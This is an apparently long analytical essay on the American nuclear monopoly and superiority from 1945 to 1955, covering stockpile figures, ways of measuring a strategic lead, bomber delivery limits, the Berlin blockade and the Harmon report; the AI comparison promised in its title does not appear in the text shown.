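# Nuclear monopoly and nuclear superiority: which kind of lead gives power, and what that implies for AI

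## What a lead in strategic arms can mean

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. No other state had one until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The United States still had many more weapons, and more aircraft and missiles to carry them, until the late 1960s. Historians still disagree about what the United States gained from this advantage, partly because a "lead" can mean several things, and a state can have one without the others. A state can be first to make a weapon but have hardly any means of using it. It can also own ten times as many weapons as its rival and still be unable to attack without suffering ruinous retaliation. People who use the nuclear case as a guide to leads in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same ambiguity.

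### The terms

First possession is the moment a state becomes the first to build and test a working example of a weapon. A monopoly is the period in which only one state has the weapon. The American nuclear monopoly ran from July 1945 to August 1949. Neither term implies much about fighting power. A third term, deployable capability, describes what a state could actually deliver in a war, given its ready weapons, carriers, crews, bases and targeting information. American deployable capability was small in the early monopoly years. At the end of 1946, the United States had 23 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, according to *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), a compilation from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals.

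Quantitative superiority means having far more warheads than a rival, or far more of the vehicles that carry them. Parity is rough equality in strategic forces by a stated measure. The measure must be stated because two states can have the same number of missiles while one has three times as many warheads on them.

A separate question is whether a state could still retaliate after a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces before it can use them. A state has a secure second strike if its forces can survive such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in reply. A larger arsenal helps but does not guarantee this. A few dozen missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find may provide a secure second strike even where several hundred bombers parked on a few airfields might not.

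A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes, and a delivery system is the bomber or missile that carries it to the target. Strategic bombers can reach another continent. They take hours to arrive, and commanders can call them back. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from a launcher on land to a target several thousand miles away in about half an hour. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) also hits distant targets, but it is launched from a submarine, which can hide at sea.

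All of these are strategic weapons, meant for the enemy's homeland. Both countries also built thousands of tactical, or non-strategic, weapons for use on or near a battlefield. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists artillery shells, land mines, depth charges, torpedoes, air defense missiles and the Davy Crockett, a launcher small enough to sit on a jeep, with a range of at most four kilometers. Each of these adds one to a country's total, just as an ICBM warhead does.

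### The counts

The US government kept the size of its nuclear stockpile secret for most of the Cold War but has since published the yearly figures. Those up to 1961, released in 1993, are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (May 2010) added those for 1962 to 2009, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) extends the series to 2023. The stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads.

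Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile (Kristensen and Norris, 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*), so the Soviet totals below are outside estimates, like those reproduced in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The figures for both sides' bombers and for Soviet missiles are based on Norris and Cochran. The figures for American missiles come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics.

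| Year | US stockpile | Soviet stockpile | US missile warheads (ICBM and SLBM) | Soviet missile warheads (ICBM and SLBM) | Bombs for US strategic bombers | Weapons for Soviet long-range bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | whole stockpile | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 0 | 0 | whole stockpile | 0 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 426 | 0 | 0 | 2,123 | 120 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 47 | 32 | 3,083 | 354 |
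| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 364 | 105 | 2,920 | 392 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 1,670 | 353 | 3,013 | 532 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2,936 | 1,759 | 3,060 | 568 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 7,022 | 2,997 | 2,576 | 568 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 | 7,560 | 6,920 | 2,428 | 568 |

From 1956, the bomber columns show the weapons the aircraft would have carried in one sortie, which is fewer than the number in storage. The American bomber column leaves out air-to-ground missiles, which added 1,140 weapons in 1980. The Soviet missile column is the estimated strategic total minus the bomber weapons.

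The balance in aircraft and missiles was even more lopsided at first. At the end of 1956 the Soviet Union had 40 intercontinental bombers. By April of that year the United States already had more than 1,100 B-47s, which were smaller bombers that could carry the new thermonuclear bombs. The Soviet long-range bomber force never grew beyond 173 aircraft. The squadrons that Norris and Cochran list add up to about 200 American ICBMs at the end of 1962, against roughly 36 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union caught up by building missiles, so the bomber counts hardly show it.

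### Ratio, gap and lag

Two rows of the table show that a lead in warheads can shrink as a ratio while growing as a gap. In 1950 the United States had 299 warheads and the Soviet Union had about 5, a ratio of 60 to 1 and a gap of 294. By 1962 the United States had 25,540 and the Soviet Union had about 3,322. The ratio had fallen to a little under 8 to 1, about an eighth of what it was in 1950, while the gap had grown to 22,218 warheads, 75 times its 1950 size.

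There is no paradox in this. Write A for the leader's stock and B for the follower's, so that the ratio is R = A/B and the gap is G = A − B. Then

G = B × (R − 1).

The gap between two stockpiles widens whenever the smaller one, B, grows by a larger factor than R − 1 shrinks, where R is the ratio of the larger stockpile to the smaller. Between 1950 and 1962, R − 1 fell roughly ninefold, from about 59 to about 6.7, while the Soviet stockpile grew more than 660-fold, so the gap widened. The American stockpile grew only 85-fold, but from a base sixty times as high. A follower that starts with five bombs can hardly fail to reduce R, since five more would halve it.

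The right measure of a lead depends on what the weapons are for. A planner who wants to aim several warheads at each enemy missile cares about something like the ratio between the two forces. A government that fears retaliation cares about how many enemy weapons would get through, which neither the ratio nor the gap measures. Suppose, for illustration, that an American first strike could have destroyed 95 percent of whatever Soviet force it attacked. It would probably have left none of five bombs, but about 25 of the 497 long-range weapons that Norris and Cochran estimate for the end of 1962. The United States had an enormous numerical lead in both cases, but in the second the surviving weapons could still have been used against it.

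The gap of 22,000 also looks less formidable because, by Gartner's count, only about 7,200 of the American warheads of 1962, or roughly a quarter, were strategic. Most of the rest were for battlefields, ships and air defense. Norris argues that the totals were arbitrary, and the requests he collects support this. An army general told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that the army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for tactical use. The head of the Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear bomber and missile arm, wanted 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, but the air force deployed only 1,000. A large gap can therefore reflect what the armed services asked for and managed to get, and be only loosely related to what the extra weapons could do against the rival.

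A third way to express a lead is lag, the time between the leader's reaching a given level and the follower's reaching it. The Soviet stockpile of 1962 was about as large as the American one had been six years before. The Soviet stockpile of 1970, at 11,643, was at a level the United States had passed around 1959, so the lag had grown to eleven years even though the ratio had fallen to 2.2 to 1. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead during the build-up at 6 to 10 years, which fits these figures fairly well. By 1970, though, lag had become a poor guide to the balance of forces, because the American stockpile had stopped growing in the late 1960s. Once a leader stops growing, a follower can match its current strength and still have a lag of a decade, since the leader first reached that level long before.

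### When the lead ended

If the American lead is defined as a monopoly on nuclear weapons, it ended on August 29, 1949, with the first Soviet test. It ended much later by every other measure.

The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in ICBMs in about 1969 or 1970. The American force stopped growing in April 1967 at 1,054 missiles (1,000 Minutemen and 54 larger Titan IIs). Subtracting bomber and submarine weapons from the Soviet strategic total leaves 1,017 ICBM warheads at the end of 1968 and 1,274 a year later. Soviet ICBMs of that period mostly carried one warhead each, so the number of missiles was roughly the same.

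The Soviet Union's total nuclear stockpile overtook the United States' in the late 1970s. In 1975 the United States had 27,519 weapons and the Soviet Union about 19,055. In 1980 the United States had 24,104 and the Soviet Union about 30,062. A straight line between the two Soviet estimates would put the change in 1978. The American total had by then been falling or flat for a decade, so American retirements contributed to the change along with Soviet production.

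The Soviet Union closed the gap in strategic warheads last, and the evidence supports "near equality in the 1980s" better than any single year. The gap in warheads lasted longer because of the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States put its first MIRVed ICBMs on alert in August 1970, just as it was losing its lead in launchers, and MIRVed submarine missiles followed in 1971. The number of American missile warheads more than doubled between 1970 and 1975, with almost no change in the number of missiles. Soviet MIRVs arrived later in the decade. The Soviet strategic total then rose from about 7,500 in 1980 to about 11,500 in 1989, while Gartner's American total stayed near 14,000. On these two series, the American lead narrowed from 1.8 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1, and the Soviet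 Union never overtook the United States before it broke up in 1991. The Defense Department's published estimates, which Norris and Cochran reproduce, show the same narrowing at an earlier stage, from 9,200 American and 5,000 Soviet warheads at the start of 1979 to 9,000 and 7,000 two years later.

Depending on the measure, the American lead ended at some point between 1949 and the end of the 1980s. The date usually given for Soviet parity, around 1970, is correct for missile launchers. But the United States then still had more than twice as many warheads in total, and it was about to extend its lead in the number of warheads its missiles could carry.

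### Totals, alert forces and treaty counts

Even for one country in one year, published figures can differ by a factor of three. The official count of the American stockpile in 1989 was 22,217 warheads. Gartner gives 13,937 strategic warheads for the same year. Norris and Cochran estimate that about 7,250 strategic weapons were on alert, meaning crews could have fired the missiles within minutes or had the bombers in the air within about fifteen minutes.

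The official total is the broadest of these. It includes tactical weapons and inactive warheads, which are kept in depots without the bottles of tritium gas they need to work properly. It excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. A count of strategic warheads alone leaves out tactical weapons but may still include spares, which were numerous for bombers. In 1962 the United States had about 6,300 bombs in stock for its strategic bombers, but the aircraft would have carried only 2,920 on a first sortie. Norris and Cochran give two reasons for the surplus. Early bombs could explode at only one strength, so planners who wanted a choice for each mission had to stock several bombs per aircraft. Planners also kept a reserve for bombers that returned and flew again.

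A country can also lead in readiness. At any moment, some missiles were under repair and some submarines were being overhauled. Of the American forces in working order, about two-thirds were on alert: nearly all the ICBMs, some 60 percent of the missile submarines and about 30 percent of the bombers. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its ICBMs on alert, but not its bombers. Only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines were at sea at a given time, though about as many more could fire from the dockside. Soviet planners expected to have time to raise readiness in a crisis. If the two countries had had identical arsenals, the United States would still have had far more weapons ready to fire on an ordinary day, but the difference would have shrunk if both sides had had a week's warning.

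Arms control treaties produced another set of numbers, because negotiators had to agree on things that each side could check. Under SALT (the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s) and START (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991), the count included several hundred American B-52 bombers that were in storage in the Arizona desert and could not have flown a mission. SALT left out the FB-111A, a smaller American bomber that was part of the nuclear war plan. Both agreements left out the Soviet Backfire bomber because negotiators treated it as a regional weapon. Cruise missiles at sea and bombs on aircraft carriers were not counted either, although some of them could have hit the other side's homeland. Kristensen and Norris add that treaties have traditionally excluded tactical warheads and strategic warheads that are not on launchers.

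MIRVs also complicated treaty counting, because nobody can see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The SALT II papers listed the American Trident I submarine missile with seven warheads because it had released seven in flight tests by May 1979, though the navy was planning to deploy it with eight. For Soviet MIRVed missiles, Norris and Cochran had to assume either the most a missile could carry or the number in the treaty rules, and they think it unlikely that every missile carried its maximum. Our World in Data's *Estimated number of nuclear warheads deliverable in first strike* counts only the strategic warheads that missiles, bombers and submarines could carry in a single strike. That is closer to deployable capability than a stockpile total is, though it too includes weapons that were not on alert.

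### How far to trust the numbers

The American totals are reliable. Outsiders had come close to them even before the government published them. Kristensen reports in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the estimate he and his colleagues made in 2009 differed from the official figure of 5,113 by 87 warheads.

Older tables give higher American figures for the 1940s. Gartner lists 6 bombs in 1945, 110 in 1948 and 369 in 1950, where the official series has 2, 50 and 299. Through 1960, each of the higher figures is the average, give or take rounding, of the official figures for that year and the next. For example, 110 is the average of 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949, and 369 is the average of 299 for 1950 and 438 for 1951. Since the American fiscal year then ended on June 30, whoever compiled the higher series was very probably estimating the stockpile at the end of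 December by averaging successive official figures. Six months matter when a stockpile grows by thousands of weapons a year. Norris and Cochran complain that historical tables often fail to state which part of the year they describe.

The choice of date also affects the example of 1950 and 1962. Comparing the Soviet estimate for 1950 with the American figure for December gives a ratio of 74 to 1 instead of 60 to 1. The Soviet stock was also so small that one bomb more or less changes the ratio a great deal. The official American figure gives 75 to 1 with four Soviet bombs and 50 to 1 with six. The evidence therefore supports nothing more precise than "roughly 60 to 1".

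Soviet figures are uncertain throughout. Moscow published virtually nothing about its forces before the late 1980s, and American agencies disagreed about them. Norris and Cochran attribute this to secrecy rules, different counting standards and bureaucratic politics. Their own strategic totals for both countries are higher than the Defense Department's published totals. Tactical weapons are the weakest part of the Soviet record. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) warns of "a great deal of uncertainty" about their number. Because they make up much of the Soviet total, the date when the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one is also uncertain.

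How much this matters depends on the period. A 10 percent error in the Soviet figure for 1962 would leave the ratio between 7 to 1 and 8.5 to 1, which is unlikely to change any argument about the early 1960s. In the late 1970s, when the Soviet stockpile was rising and the American one was falling, the same error would shift the date when the Soviet stockpile became the larger by about a year in either direction.

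## 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb

During its four years of monopoly, the United States had few atomic bombs and few aircraft that could carry them, and for part of that time it had no organized crews to assemble the bombs. Soviet leaders still feared an American atomic attack, but they blockaded Berlin, where the United States had troops, fourteen months before their own first test. Historians disagree about how much power the monopoly gave the United States over the Soviet Union. They dispute both what the American air force could have done with its bombs and what Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, believed it could do.

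### What it took to deliver a bomb

Most American bombs of these years followed the design of the Nagasaki bomb. A thick shell of high explosive surrounded a ball of plutonium, called the core, and squeezed it inward when the explosive went off. The initiator, a small device in the middle of the core, released neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction. It contained polonium-210, a radioactive metal that loses half its radioactivity every 138 days. Plutonium cores could last for decades, but initiators became too weak to use within months, so the United States had to keep making new initiators just to maintain its stockpile.

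Bombs were stored as parts, and in 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (Avey 2019). A B-29 needed an altered bomb bay to carry the bomb and a base abroad to reach targets in the Soviet Union. American planners had little detailed information about those targets and no fighters to escort the bombers.

Finding suitable bases was difficult. According to *A Narrow Victory* (Borowski, 1981), military planners working on Broiler, a war plan of late 1947, considered Britain, the area around Cairo and Suez, and Japan with the nearby Ryukyu Islands. Most Soviet targets were within range of Egypt, but the planners realized that the air force could not build up bases there quickly enough and that Soviet troops might overrun them. That left English bases as the best choice.

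The Atomic Energy Commission, not the air force, held the bombs. It was a civilian agency that took over the bomb program from the army in January 1947. Strategic Air Command objected that it could not use the weapons quickly and well unless its crews knew them and had them at hand. President Harry Truman considered a transfer in July 1948 and refused, partly because a presidential election was four months away.

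A shortage at any one of these steps limited the whole attack. If crews could assemble only two bombs a day, the air force could use at most two a day, even with fifty in storage.

### How much of it existed

Estimates of the number of modified bombers differ. Norris and Cochran give 23 for the end of 1946, and Jacob Battle, in a report published by West Point, gives 22 for 1947. Avey gives 30 to 35 from 1946 until the middle of 1948. All of them belonged to the 509th Bomb Group at Roswell, New Mexico, the unit that had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The table lists the aircraft alongside the bombs and the means of assembling them. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.

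| Year | Bombs in the official count | Combined yield (kilotons) | Bombers able to carry them | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | the 509th group | civilian teams |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 23 to 35 | civilian teams |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 22 to 35 | no organized teams in April |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | two groups, one still changing aircraft | two bombs a day |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | B-29s, the newer B-50s and a few B-36s | more teams, but too few for 100 bombs at once |

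On April 3, 1947, Truman was visibly shocked to learn how small the American atomic stockpile was. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1969), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, says that David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, gave him a short report with the number of bombs left blank, and told him the number aloud. It was probably seven, the number for which all the necessary parts existed. None was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble bombs had broken up, and their military replacements had not finished training.

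The official series has 9 bombs for 1946 and 13 for 1947, so even these small totals seem to overstate what the air force could have used. The report to Truman listed other weaknesses: stocks of some critical parts were dangerously small, the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington, were in a precarious condition, and uranium ore was short. Two weeks later Lilienthal told Truman that the commission had authorized an extra shift at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, where the chemical company Monsanto made the polonium for initiators.

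The Atomic Energy Commission guarded the number of bombs so closely that very few people knew it. Truman had Lilienthal keep the written figures out of the White House files. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the commission, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

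Military planners meanwhile counted on far more bombs than existed. In September 1945, when the country had material for one or two, Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. He assumed that lost aircraft, misses and duds would leave fewer than half working as intended. Late that year, another group of planners estimated that 196 bombs could wreck the industry behind Soviet military power. These estimates were not a plan for an attack. Borowski writes that General Dwight Eisenhower, then head of the army, took part in a long briefing on the war plan for a presidential committee of five civilians and finally told them that there was no war plan.

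The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, adopted an emergency war plan called Halfmoon on May 19, 1948. The planners assumed that the United States would use atomic bombs, though Truman had not assured them that it would. General George Kenney, who commanded Strategic Air Command, thought he would need to deliver 200 bombs at once. The stockpile held only about 50, and the teams available that summer would have needed more than three months to assemble 200.

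### The Berlin blockade

After the war the Soviet Union occupied eastern Germany, and the United States, Britain and France occupied the west. The four powers also divided Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In 1948 the western powers began to merge their zones into a West German state and announced a new currency for them. Stalin saw this as the start of a hostile bloc with German industry behind it. Soviet forces stopped road traffic from western Germany to Berlin on June 19 and cut the last rail and water routes on June 24. Stalin hoped the western powers would have to negotiate over Germany as a whole if they wanted to stay in the city.

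The atomic monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade. Avey points out that a simple theory of deterrence has trouble explaining this, since the Soviet bomb program was advancing quickly and Stalin could have waited for it. He argues that Stalin didn't wait because the West German state would have existed by then. A monopoly gives little protection against a challenge that the rival thinks it must make now and can keep small.

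Truman chose to keep American forces in Berlin and supply the city by air. In July he also sent B-29s to Europe. About 90 were there by the end of the month, including 60 that had just flown to Britain. Newspapers and many later historians took them for atomic bombers. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, judges that Truman meant them as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary.

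The B-29s sent to Europe in mid-1948 could drop only conventional bombs. Two American groups had or were getting bombers that could carry atomic weapons, but neither went to Europe. The 509th was training in Labrador, and the 43rd was in the United States, converting to the new B-50. No atomic bombs left the country. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the air force in Europe, thought the B-29s were not much use in combat. The commander of the first squadron to arrive in Germany did not know what kind of bombs he would have to load, and suspected that his aircraft would end up hauling coal for the airlift. Kenney complained that American diplomats were not using the bombers "as a club".

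Stalin probably knew that the bombers carried no atomic weapons. Borowski infers this from what Soviet intelligence could have observed, though no Soviet document confirms it. The newspapers had made the 509th famous, and it left North America only for atomic tests in the Pacific and one training visit to Japan. The groups that went to Europe had served ordinary tours abroad before. Avey cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who concludes that Soviet intelligence was accurate even about the number of American bombs. Avey is less sure how much Stalin himself knew about the details of American war plans.

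The Soviet government lifted the blockade in May 1949. In exchange, the western powers agreed to a meeting of foreign ministers, where the Soviet Union confirmed western access to Berlin. The creation of a West German state went ahead. Stalin got nothing he wanted, and the immediate reason was that the airlift had succeeded, although officials on both sides had doubted it could feed the city.

### Whether the threat was hollow

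Borowski concludes that the airlift won the contest and that the atomic threat was nearly empty. The air force could not have carried out the atomic attack at the center of the Halfmoon war plan. Truman's choice of aircraft also showed his reluctance to use the bomb to anyone who knew which units had it. Borowski argues that if Truman had wanted to threaten Moscow, he would have sent at least one squadron of the 509th. The United States also had no other way to stop a Soviet army that moved into West Berlin or beyond, so in Borowski's view Truman was fortunate that Stalin did not test the threat.

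Avey accepts nearly all of these facts about readiness but argues that they don't settle the matter, because Stalin was restrained by what he expected a war to bring. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko later recalled that the Soviet General Staff had worried about what the United States could do to Soviet cities with just 10 to 15 bombs. The official count of American bombs passed 10 between mid-1946 and mid-1947. Stalin told his scientists in 1945 that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power, and in 1950 he feared that a few bombs could destroy Moscow. On June 30, 1948, six days after the blockade began and before the B-29s reached Britain, the Soviet leadership approved new air defenses, above all for Moscow. If Stalin already expected the Americans to use atomic bombs in any war, the arrival of ordinary B-29s would have made no difference to him.

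Borowski's argument about assembly crews is also weaker for a long war. An American force that could prepare two bombs a day could not deliver a sudden knockout blow, but neither side expected a short war. The Soviet Union could not stop American production, so the United States could have kept building and dropping bombs for as long as the fighting lasted. Soviet leaders who looked a year or two ahead therefore had reason to fear the American force, even if it was not ready in the first week.

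Soviet conduct during the blockade fits this account. Soviet forces did not shoot at the transport planes or jam their radar, and Soviet officers kept working with western ones at the center that managed air traffic over Berlin. Food, coal and other goods still reached the western sectors from the Soviet zone. The Soviet army in Germany made no preparations for an attack. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin accepted defeat although he had far more troops in the area. So the airlift and the bomb may both help explain the outcome. The airlift worked partly because the Soviets let it work, and one reason they did so may have been fear of a war that would turn atomic.

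Avey concedes that there is no direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American atomic response in their decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons to avoid war. By an American estimate, his country had lost perhaps a quarter of its industrial capital to the Germans. The American economy was still almost three times the size of the Soviet one in 1949, and he had seen how much the United States could mobilize between 1941 and 1945. A Soviet leader facing the same America without atomic bombs might well have left the transport planes alone too.

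The same doubt applies to the other cases in which Stalin gave way. In August 1945 he dropped a request for an occupation zone in Japan after Truman refused it. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran, late but completely, and stopped pressing his demands on Turkey over the straits to the Black Sea. He gave little help to the Greek communists. Avey reads these retreats as signs of caution under the monopoly. But Stalin had less at stake in these places than in Germany, and Britain and the United States would have resisted him there even without the bomb.

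In other matters the bomb seems to have made Stalin harder to deal with. American officials had hoped he would be more willing to compromise after Hiroshima, but his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a deliberately tough line at the London conference of September 1945. Holloway thinks Stalin feared that looking weak would invite more pressure. The monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Holloway concludes that it made Stalin more restrained in using force but also less willing to bargain. This explains the record better than the view that the bomb was irrelevant or the view that it gave Washington the upper hand.

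The clearest gain from the monopoly was on the American side. The Soviet army had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union and at least 135 more at home. In March 1949 the British estimated that the western countries could field about ten against it. American leaders nonetheless promised to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, and Holloway argues that the bomb gave them the confidence to make that promise. Without it, they might have refused the risk of facing a much larger army, or have had to pay for a much larger army of their own.

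### The build-up of 1948 and 1949

The force became much stronger while the blockade was still on. Moody's official history, *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), dates the decision to build a powerful atomic bomber force to the end of 1947, though tight budgets slowed the buildup until the Korean War. The shortage of bomb material was one of the first obstacles to be overcome. In April and May 1948 the United States held the Sandstone tests, three explosions at Enewetak atoll in the Pacific, which proved new kinds of core that needed less material per bomb and could combine plutonium with uranium-235. A year earlier, the commission had asked Truman for such tests and for a weapon that made better use of uranium-235.

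The stockpile more than tripled between mid-1948 and mid-1949. By Avey's figures, the average yield stayed at about 25 kilotons, so nearly all of the growth in total explosive power came from having more bombs. The new cores also went into the Mark 4, the first atomic bomb designed for factory production. Earlier bombs had been closer to laboratory devices.

Truman's wishes became somewhat clearer too. On September 13, 1948, he told James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again but would do so if necessary. Three days later he approved a policy paper, NSC 30, which required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war but left the decision to use them to him.

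LeMay took over Strategic Air Command that autumn. According to the foreword to Meilinger's *Bomber* (2012), a history of the command, half the bombers in its B-29 groups were out of action and the crews were only partly trained. He ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one crew hit the target. Half of the 303 simulated bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet (nearly two miles) from the aiming point. LeMay drilled the crews and over the following years turned the command into a highly trained force, but most of that change came after the monopoly had ended.

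Assembly also improved slowly. The air force began to train more teams in 1948, but General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, told Kenney that July that there would not be enough teams to send out 100 bombs at once until 1951. The new B-36 had a range of 7,200 miles and could fly over the Arctic to the Soviet Union from American bases, which would eventually reduce the need for forward bases. In 1949 there were still few B-36s, and their crews had little experience.

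### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. The Chiefs gave the question to six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues delivered their answer, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, on May 12, 1949, the day the Berlin blockade ended.

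The committee examined Trojan, the plan that succeeded Halfmoon. Strategic Air Command would attack targets in seventy Soviet cities, mainly with atomic bombs, in about thirty days. The committee estimated that this would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. Of the 28 million people in those cities, it estimated that as many as 2.7 million would die and there would be another 4 million casualties. The oil industry would suffer the most damage, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short.

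The committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously weaken the government's hold on the population. It thought most Soviet citizens would take the attack as proof of what their leaders had told them about foreign powers, and would fight harder. The loss of industry would not be permanent. Worst for the defense of Europe, the bombing would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though the army would weaken later as its fuel and equipment ran down.

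Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet capacity for war, and they recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs agreed with most of their report but thought its conclusions on morale were only informed opinion. They added that damage to some chosen industries would be well above the average.

These estimates also rested on a generous assumption. Forrestal's question was about the effect of the attack if it succeeded, so the committee took it as given that every planned bomb would reach its target area. Another study was to examine the chances of that. The committee further assumed a circular error probable (CEP) of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. The mock attack on Dayton had produced 10,100. If misses scatter around the aiming point in the usual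 bell-shaped pattern, the share of bombs that fall within a distance r of it is

P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²).

American air planners had estimated from photographs of Hiroshima that the bomb destroyed buildings out to about 7,000 feet. With the committee's figure for accuracy, 98 percent of bombs would have fallen within that distance of the aiming point, compared with only 28 percent with the Dayton figure. Accuracy presumably improved as LeMay's crews practiced, and bombs that missed a factory could still have devastated a city. But the estimate of 30 to 40 percent was for a much better force than the air force had in 1948.

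The Joint Chiefs incorporated the finding into their next emergency plan, Offtackle, which they approved in December 1949. According to Holloway's summary, they expected Soviet armies to overrun most of Western Europe despite the bombing. The allies would hold Britain and North Africa, continue the air attacks, and then fight their way back onto the continent, as they had in 1943 and 1944. This was also an argument against the preventive war that some Americans were proposing by then, since even a first strike with every available bomb would probably have led to years of ground fighting.

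## 1949 to 1955, when the Soviet Union had the bomb but few means to deliver it

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in August 1949, but in the next six years it added far more nuclear strength than it had during the monopoly. Its stockpile grew from 170 bombs to 2,422, and the air force acquired the jet bombers, tankers and overseas bases to deliver them quickly. The Soviet Union had perhaps 200 bombs in 1955 and hardly any aircraft that could reach the United States and return. Some American officers and officials wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared, but Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, refused to start a war for that reason. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, they also found it hard to gain much by hinting that they might use nuclear weapons.

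### The American build-up

Only the American figures in the table are official.

| Year | US stockpile | Soviet stockpile | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 to 1 | 169 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 to 1 | 294 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 18 to 1 | 413 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 17 to 1 | 791 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 to 1 | 1,049 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 11 to 1 | 1,553 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 to 1 | 2,222 |

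The ratio of American to Soviet weapons fell steeply while the Soviet Union had almost nothing, then seems to have risen slightly after 1953. The Soviet stockpile of 1955 was about as large as the American one had been in late 1949, so the Soviet lag had grown from four years to six. Even the American count is uncertain. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) cites a Defense Department paper of June 1953 with a handwritten total of 1,600, well above the official 1,169.

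The new bomb designs of 1948 made this growth technically possible, but Truman was slow to pay for a larger force. In January 1950 he asked for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, led the review, and his team delivered its paper, NSC-68, that April. They warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and they called for a rapid build-up of all the armed forces. Nitze expected this to cost about $50 billion a year. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he left the figure out because other officials would not have agreed to the paper if it had been included.

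Truman did not adopt the paper at first. Ojserkis points out in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* that in May 1950 Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget proposed since the war and asked his secretary of defense to look for another $500 million in cuts. North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, and within two years the American military budget had nearly tripled. Ojserkis argues that Truman's main worry was the size of the Soviet army in central Europe, which the invasion made more alarming. If so, the loss of the monopoly explains only part of the build-up.

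The money paid for the largest nuclear weapons plants yet built. Designers also cut the weight of bombs from about five tons for the one dropped on Nagasaki to less than one ton for the Mark 7 of 1952, which a fighter-bomber could carry. The navy altered aircraft carriers to take nuclear weapons.

The American ability to deliver atomic bombs improved even more than bomb production. In June 1950 the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could drop an atomic bomb on the Soviet Union, but Dingman notes that none was stationed abroad. Strategic Air Command's planners thought it would take three months to bomb Moscow into submission, because they lacked forward bases and overseas fuel. By 1955 the United States had about 450 bases in 36 countries, according to the diplomat Charles Bohlen, whom Ojserkis quotes. Hundreds of tanker aircraft could refuel bombers in flight, which made the bases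 less essential. When LeMay left the command in 1957, it had 2,000 bombers, 800 tankers and nearly 224,000 people, according to Meilinger's history.

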